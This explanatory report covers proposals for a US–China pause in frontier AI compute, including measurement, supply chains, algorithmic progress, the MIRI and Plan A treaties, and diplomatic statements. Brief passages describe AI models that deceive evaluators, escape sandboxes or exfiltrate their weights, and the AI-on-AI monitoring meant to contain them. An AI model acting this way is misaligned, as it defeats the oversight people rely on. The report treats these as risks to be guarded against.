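# Enforcing a pause in AI computing power between rival states

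## What a compute pause restricts

A compute pause is an agreement between states to stop work that would make frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their day, more capable. The states enforce it on each other by limiting computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Pacing, a milder arrangement, would slow development without halting it. Proposals centre on the United States and China because most work on frontier models takes place there. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two governments.

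The case for such an agreement rests on the dangers of future systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites threats to national security and possibly to humanity as a whole, and argues that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI development even if they see no reason to use it yet. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose researchers advocate a halt. Barnett also points out that a government that only wanted to slow training, or steer it towards safer methods, would need largely the same means of monitoring chips.

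### Measuring compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that advance frontier AI. Algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns, and data are the text, images and other material it learns from. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that the chips perform. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the peak speed of the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assumes that the main phase of training achieves only 15% to 35% of that peak. At 30%, ten thousand H800s working for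 ninety days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth as much.

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, converts every type into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By January 2026 the cumulative world total had passed 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips, as Denain and Wu note, so a large cluster of H800s may train models less efficiently than a cluster of H100s with the same total.

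### Training, running and experimenting

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using a large amount of data until it performs well. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. According to Barnett, training a frontier model requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running a copy requires a single cluster of a few chips. Inference still takes a large share of the world's compute because companies serve so many users at once.

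A pause would aim at training because inspectors can find the tens of thousands of chips it requires far more easily than every small cluster that might hold a copy of a dangerous model. A state could delete such a model afterwards, but weights are software, and Barnett doubts that the state could prove to a rival that no copy remained.

Developers also use compute for experiments, for generating training data and for models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that produce released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They find 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures measure spending rather than operations, and the sample is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's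 compute in 2025 at roughly half R&D and half inference. If the 2024 proportion still held, final training runs took only about 5% of the company's compute, and a limit on the size of single runs would leave most of the rest free for experiments.

### Why regulators look to chips

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies supply it.

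Frontier training is detectable because it needs large buildings, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 gigawatts.

Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the American government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed and memory, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

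The same report acknowledges that a satellite image may reveal a data centre but not what its chips compute, and that a determined state could build underground at extra cost. It also acknowledges that compute is only a rough proxy for danger, since some specialised models, such as those in biology, may be hazardous even though they need little compute.

### From lithography machines to cloud customers

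Few companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a user. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes most of the steps. Designers send their plans to a factory, almost always one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The factory etches the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only one company builds. It then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and supplied by other firms. Finished chips go to data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out.

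| Step | Main companies | Home of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Chip factories | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |
| Cloud customers at the frontier | OpenAI, Anthropic | United States |

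Memory is currently the tightest constraint on supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes all three memory suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Ownership is also concentrated at the far end of the chain, where the five American data-centre companies in the table held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. However, a company with its headquarters in one country may build data centres in another, and TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

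China has a partly separate chip supply chain. Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, makes its processors without TSMC because American export controls restrict its access. Outsiders know less about China's stock of chips than about America's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

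Washington and Beijing therefore could not limit world production by themselves. They would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate. Foreign inspectors could enter Chinese factories only with Beijing's consent.

### What an agreement could limit

States could limit the size of training runs, the stock of chips, the growth of that stock, or research. The plan Barnett describes combines all four. It bans training above a set number of FLOP (drafts differ on the number), gathers existing chips into monitored data centres, tracks new chips from the factory, and restricts research that would undermine the ban.

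A ceiling on training runs directly affects the models that worry governments, and people could keep using existing models. To check compliance, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A violator might also split a run across many small sites, which is called distributed training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further gaps. A developer can run a finished model for longer on each answer, or train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

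A limit on the stock of chips would constrain every use of them, including lawful services. To enforce it, the parties would have to find chips that buyers already hold, some perhaps in military data centres, and states that expect a ban may stockpile beforehand. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because distributed training would let many sites train a model together.

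Barnett judges that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already in circulation, and that a limit on growth would have a large effect quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock of AI computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. Growth has continued since then, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 report a 2.6-fold increase in a year. But a freeze on deliveries would leave existing chips in place, and these stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

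Research is the hardest of the four to observe. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and notes that few people can advance the frontier, so recruiting them for a secret programme would be hard to hide. Watching for recruitment would help less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Enforcement without a higher authority

No authority can inspect the United States and China and punish their violations the way regulators and courts can with companies inside a country. Each would have to check for itself whether the other was complying, and respond to a violation by its own means. Scher and colleagues therefore build their draft around independent checks by both governments.

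Even a state that counted its own chips honestly would have to convince its rival of this, and the rival might ask to see military sites. Barnett adds that mutual verification can fail merely because governments think the monitoring is easy to fool. The checks must also withstand a much stronger opponent than a company evading a domestic rule. Scher and Thiergart plan for evasion attempts by a state with ample money and expertise. A state that held back alone, without assurance that its rival was doing the same, would risk falling behind.

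### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a model that takes nine units of compute today takes three next year and one the year after. A compute ceiling that prevented dangerous models when the parties signed would eventually allow them unless the parties lowered it. Later, clusters too small to monitor would be enough to train them. In the extreme case Barnett describes, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

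Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found gains of 2× to 6× a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates of about 3× to 4×. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found values from 1.1× to 300× in the literature. His own best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60× figure by tracking the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. Ho also calculates a much lower figure, 2.23×, from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

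The estimates imply the following chip requirements in two years for a run that needs 10,000 chips today, assuming the same run time and type of chip.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Ho calculates it | 2.23× | about 2,000 |
| 2024 study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2,500 to 280 |
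| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 100 (2,500 to 4) |
| MIRI | about 60× | 3 |

Inspectors might find two thousand chips. They would have little hope of finding three.

The estimates differ partly because there is little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a trend line may be based on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10×, but called its method "quite unreliable". The rest of the disagreement is about where the gains come from, which matters more for a pause than the average rate.

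The efficiency gains from better algorithms may depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put algorithmic progress at 22,000× over a decade, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that it could be only 20× for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the improvement came from two changes that help in large runs: the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, a cap on the size of training runs would also limit part of the efficiency gain. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results at 10²³ are extrapolated.

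The other explanation is better data, including data from distillation, which is much less favourable to a pause. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A laboratory under a strict ceiling could keep making such gains as long as it had access to a stronger model. Ho believes that both explanations are partly true and that neither accounts for all the observations.

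Chip limits might also slow the discovery of new algorithms. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically, and recommends legal restrictions alongside them. Both findings can hold, because a moderate cap may leave enough hardware to test most ideas. A pause of several years would therefore need either limits on research or a cap that the parties kept lowering, and each reduction would mean inspecting more clusters, including smaller ones.

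## The terms of the proposed agreements

Two groups have published detailed proposals for a compute agreement between the United States and China. MIRI published the draft by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A in July 2026. Both groups want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers have worked out how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment. MIRI's agreement would stop new training well below the present frontier. Plan A would let models improve for several more years under joint supervision, then pause development at a much higher level. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, advise against negotiating such limits for now.

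### MIRI's draft

The draft sets two thresholds for new training runs. The parties would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues call the Strict Threshold. For runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP and the Strict Threshold, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to train under its supervision. Smaller runs would need no permission. Ten thousand H800 chips working at 30% of their peak speed would pass the Strict Threshold in about four days.

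An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, partly because a small council can change the terms quickly. The proposal calls for nearly every other state to join the agreement in time. By the proposal's estimate, a bargain without global enforcement would hold only until the next most advanced developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

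Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and owners would move them into declared data centres. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these centres. Outside them, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

A short calculation shows how the chip limit fits the two thresholds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a training run achieves half of that, sixteen chips together perform

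16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes about four years. At 30% of peak speed, which is more typical of large runs, the same sixteen chips would need 24 days for 10²² FLOP and more than six years for the Strict Threshold.

An unmonitored site could therefore exceed the lower threshold within weeks, possibly without anyone noticing. It would take too long to exceed the upper threshold alone. But a hundred such sites, with 1,600 chips between them, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 14 days if they could train one model together without losing speed.

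Better algorithms would also shrink this margin. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which sixteen chips could complete in two weeks, would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. With the tenfold yearly gain that Ho considers most likely, this would take two years.

### Restrictions on research

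For this reason the draft also prohibits research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or that would help someone evade the inspections. The ban is meant to guard against sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump during a pause might come with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach outside deep learning, the family of methods behind current models, that needs far less hardware.

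The proposed prohibition would be narrow, with explicit exemptions for specialised applications such as self-driving cars. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would interview these people and also rely on whistleblowers and intelligence work. The agreement would permit medium-sized runs that use only approved methods, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in one, it would suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research.

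Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign such terms. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little of either government, and adding restrictions as political support grows. They argue that arms control agreements have usually developed this way.

### Are the thresholds too low?

Companies have already released models trained with more compute than the Strict Threshold allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People use both without the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Under the draft, a laboratory could not train another general model with that much compute, even for a plainly harmless purpose.

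Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They also expect algorithms to improve before an agreement takes effect, so the same threshold would by then allow more capable models. Waiting for clearer signs of danger would also make enforcement harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive checks. The parties could also revise the thresholds later.

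This is a good argument for a margin of safety, but it does not show why the margin should be this wide. The point about better algorithms applies mainly to the years before the agreement, because the research restrictions, if they worked, would slow progress afterwards. The choice of 10²⁴ over, say, 10²⁵ FLOP depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The paper treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower will give more weight to the drawbacks the paper lists: people would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

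They also take seriously the worry that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison assumes superintelligence is within reach.

### Plan A

Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a year-by-year story in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*. The accompanying announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

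The most complete short account of the terms is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan but gives a personal view of it. In the plan's scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation to China in the late 2020s. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into "whitesites", data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

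In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train stronger models in these data centres. The two governments limit how capable the models can be, and they raise that limit at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the models.

Under Plan A, the pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts. Companies stop making their models more capable but run them in enormous numbers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the public receives a dividend from the new wealth. Governments use tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, which is slow only compared with an unrestricted race.

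The plan's proponents chose this level because they think people could still contain such systems. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with too little outgoing bandwidth to copy their weights elsewhere in any reasonable time. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. During the pause, the expert-level systems would do most of the research on how to align their more capable successors.

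Larsen and colleagues also want companies to publish their training methods and everything else that happens in frontier research clusters, while data centres that serve customers stay private. They expect this openness to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let companies in other countries catch up. A collapse of the deal would be dangerous, however, because the world would have accumulated much more compute in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the race that followed could be much faster than it would have been without an agreement. Plan A anticipates this problem, and its terms include destroying the data centres built after the deal was made if the deal breaks down.

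### Where the two plans differ

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Size of training runs, unmonitored chips, research towards superintelligence | Capability of models, growth in compute |
| Length | Potentially decades | Pause from the mid-2030s to about 2040, longer if necessary |
| Inspection | Coalition inspectors, with independent checks by the United States and China | Each side audits the other's data centres |
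| Condition for ending | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse | Confidence that advanced AI is aligned |
| Gains for members | Security and access to computing for permitted uses | Expert-level AI, data centres and a share of the wealth |

The plans differ most on research. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid the discovery of better algorithms, whereas Plan A would have companies publish them. Publication reduces the advantage of racing in secret and makes it easier to see what a rival is doing, but it also gives new methods to anyone who has hidden some chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts that academic hardware may one day be enough to train a dangerous model, at which point no agreement between distrustful states could work. It treats that point as a deadline for finishing the alignment research. Scher and colleagues want to prevent it from ever being reached, so their agreement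 depends on monitoring researchers as well as hardware.

Sources disagree about how long the pause should last. Astral Codex Ten argues that a very long pause is dangerous because the treaty might collapse or a hidden project might succeed. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments would need time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power.

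Whether ten years could be enough depends on how much of the work AI can do. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion fast, trustworthy AI researchers might plausibly finish in a few years. Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI for this work an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be impossible to control. Their view implies that Plan A's pause comes too late, while Kokotajlo's implies that MIRI's early halt would deprive researchers of their best tool.

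Neither plan has a precise test for when to end the pause. Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers should first have several years of success and a consensus that their methods work. Scher and colleagues would also want strong safeguards against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to take development further. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. According to Astral Codex Ten, before superintelligence is developed, governments would give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy.

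Plan A is also vague about how to set limits. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator above them. In the forum discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors says that they debated how much structure to impose and deliberately left states to settle most questions case by case. But two rivals that must raise a ceiling together will need a way to decide whether a model has reached it, and a FLOP threshold at least gives inspectors a number to check.

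Members would gain very different things. China is behind, so Plan A would give it enforced parity with America, access to American methods and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. MIRI's agreement has the same problem, since America's lead would be worth less once nobody could build on it. Other countries would get more from Plan A than from MIRI's draft, including some of the new data centres. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something similar at only 5% to 20%.

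### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two governments can make binding agreements "with real teeth" at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would make its own AI safer to protect its own country, whatever the other does. The two would still warn each other of new threats and compare ways to test models for abilities such as discovering new pathogens or escaping an operator's control.

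Such exchanges carry some risk, because a test for a dangerous ability may give clues about how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. He thinks the United States should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

These talks would have no inspections to support them. Sheehan believes that officials can often tell from a serious technical conversation whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it. This is much weaker evidence than a count of chips, and he admits that understanding a danger does not guarantee action. He still favors talking because he thinks governments with no information will assume that their rival has abandoned safety and so have another reason to race.

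*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts Sheehan's idea and suggests an agenda that covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. It cites a 2024 joint statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its policy conditional on the other's, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

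Even talks this modest can fail. MacCarthy and Schonander recall a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. The two recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with specialists, and that the talks leave out export controls and China's preference for open-source models. Sheehan agrees that the talks should leave out export controls, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips.

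Parallel action suits measures that a government would want even if its rival did nothing, such as better tests before a model's release. It suits a long pause less well because it would not reassure either state that the other had stopped too. Sheehan concedes that his proposal may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, and regards binding agreements as a possible bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and release restrictions only after a gradual process had restored some trust. The dialogue they propose could in practice resemble the first stage of MIRI's path, although they reject a binding treaty as the goal of that dialogue.

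Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One measure he supports would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. He expects American restraint to slow China as well, because he believes Chinese progress largely follows American progress.

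## What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

All of these proposals depend on both governments wanting them, and neither has yet publicly offered to slow frontier development. American officials have openly rejected a pause. Chinese officials have criticised the Americans who call for one but have not said whether China would join a slowdown on terms it considered fair, so what Beijing wants is largely open to interpretation.

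### Geneva and Peru, 2024

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel and authorised further talks for the following year. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that those talks, held in Geneva, drifted into trade and politics. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back.

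Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, offers two explanations, neither of which requires bad faith. He thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thinks they cared less than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a model that can do any intellectual task a person can, so the risk of losing control of one seemed remote to them. These are American accounts, and a Chinese delegate might remember the same meeting as an American attempt to discuss safety while avoiding the restrictions that mattered most to Beijing.

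When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they issued a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls this "a breaking of the seal". The statement shows that the two governments could agree on something about AI only months after a failed meeting. But it covers only one military use of AI, doesn't limit chips or training, and doesn't require either side to let inspectors in. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but says it did not seem particularly interested.

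### Washington: warnings without a pause

The administration's interest grew in spring 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually capable of cyberattacks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He said most of them believed the winner of the race would take everything. A government can support an emergency channel while still trying to win the race, because warning a rival about an accident does not require either side to train less.

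Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. On 8 September, before the next round of talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, ruled out a pause. "We can't pause," he said at a public event. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, points out that this objection rests on a prediction about China. If the prediction is the real obstacle, Chinese cooperation could change Washington's mind. But it may instead be a convenient reason for a decision the administration would make anyway. Bessent did not cite a Chinese refusal in the remark, and Beijing's best-known public answer to calls for a slowdown came six days later.

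Trump's own remarks lean towards the less hopeful interpretation. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, the president played down the idea that his administration should step in. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) quotes what he wrote about AI on social media on 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington: "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." He presumably meant that governments should leave the industry alone, not that the technology should stop advancing. Xi was less definite, saying the same day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

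The administration does intervene in some ways. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system for frontier models, compulsory in practice, which officials built over a few months in 2026. They used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. At a meeting of G20 finance ministers in late August, Bessent previewed an agenda that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. All of this concerns who may use a finished model. A pause would have to restrict training, and the administration's public position on training has been that it will not slow American companies down.

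### The Chinese foreign ministry's answer

On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, about the calls to slow frontier AI development. The reporter also mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security.

In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which he said served no one's interest. He added that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all". The version in the state-run Global Times, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, has "threat narratives" instead of "fear-mongering", which makes the link to Amodei's claim about China clearer.

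Some headlines presented Guo's answer as a refusal. Forbes BiH published a Bosnian version of a Forbes article under the title *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* ("China rejects calls to slow the development of AI"), but the article notes that Guo did not comment directly on the proposals to slow the pace. In an interview with The Indian Express, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, likewise interpreted the answer as a response to Amodei's framing of the issue rather than a position on any particular way of pacing development.

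The second half of Guo's answer closely repeats what another spokesman, Lin Jian, had said on 16 July about an open and inclusive technology "for good and for all" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Lin was responding to a question about whether China wanted to dominate AI and whether its open-source models were a trap. Since Guo fell back on a standard formula, he probably had no instructions to announce a new policy. His answer therefore does not show whether China would reject a slowdown or be interested in one. The formula does favour development, though, and a government eager to slow down could easily have said something warmer.

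The *Global Times* went further in an editorial on 13 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* quotes its description of Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Amodei had called for both pacing and continued restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Forbes BiH reports that the editorial's main complaint was about the order of these steps, with America first stifling Chinese development to widen the gap and then opening conditional negotiations about slowing down. That complaint is compatible with accepting a slowdown that began from a different position, but the editorial does not propose one, and a tabloid editorial does not commit the government to anything.

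### What Chinese regulators and scholars write

Chinese technical documents cover some of the same dangers that the American companies discuss. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, drafts China's standards in this field. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors, along with models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework also asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September, China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that bypass their sandboxes, or closed test environments.

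This makes it hard to argue that Beijing is unaware of the risks, which was a plausible explanation of the Geneva talks. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do. The framework is guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to follow a model through training. China's binding rules, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and kept it for internal use would apparently fall outside them. Even publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. China would therefore need new rules, or a direct order to its companies, before it could pause training.

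Senior officials use more general language. The head of the Ministry of State Security has written in favour of more quickly building a system to manage AI security risks. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi asked governments to take AI's risks seriously and keep the technology "always under human control". He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. But he said in the same speech that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Ng and Chan report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that he also criticised American curbs on sharing technology. Chinese statements usually address safety and access to technology together.

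Chinese scholars differ, at least in emphasis. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, draws attention to money. Anthropic called for a slowdown on 4 June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Zhao does not think financial pressure alone can explain such calls. A company short of money may put off expensive training, but it may equally rush out products to show investors growth.

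The same centre was more hopeful about governments. In its commentary on the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation between the two countries on AI "promising". *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries should work together on both developing and governing AI. Xiao Qian's essay says they should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation. Her centre at Tsinghua has held fourteen unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology.

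That work on vocabulary matters because "loss of control" has many different meanings in Chinese discussions, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress cites. Two leaders could both promise to keep AI under human control while one was thinking of a model that escapes its developer and the other of a model that escapes the state's supervision.

### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

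During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to keep talking about AI. According to the White House fact sheet, as summarised in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026), the two governments would call the technology "super intelligence" where the term applied, hold a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

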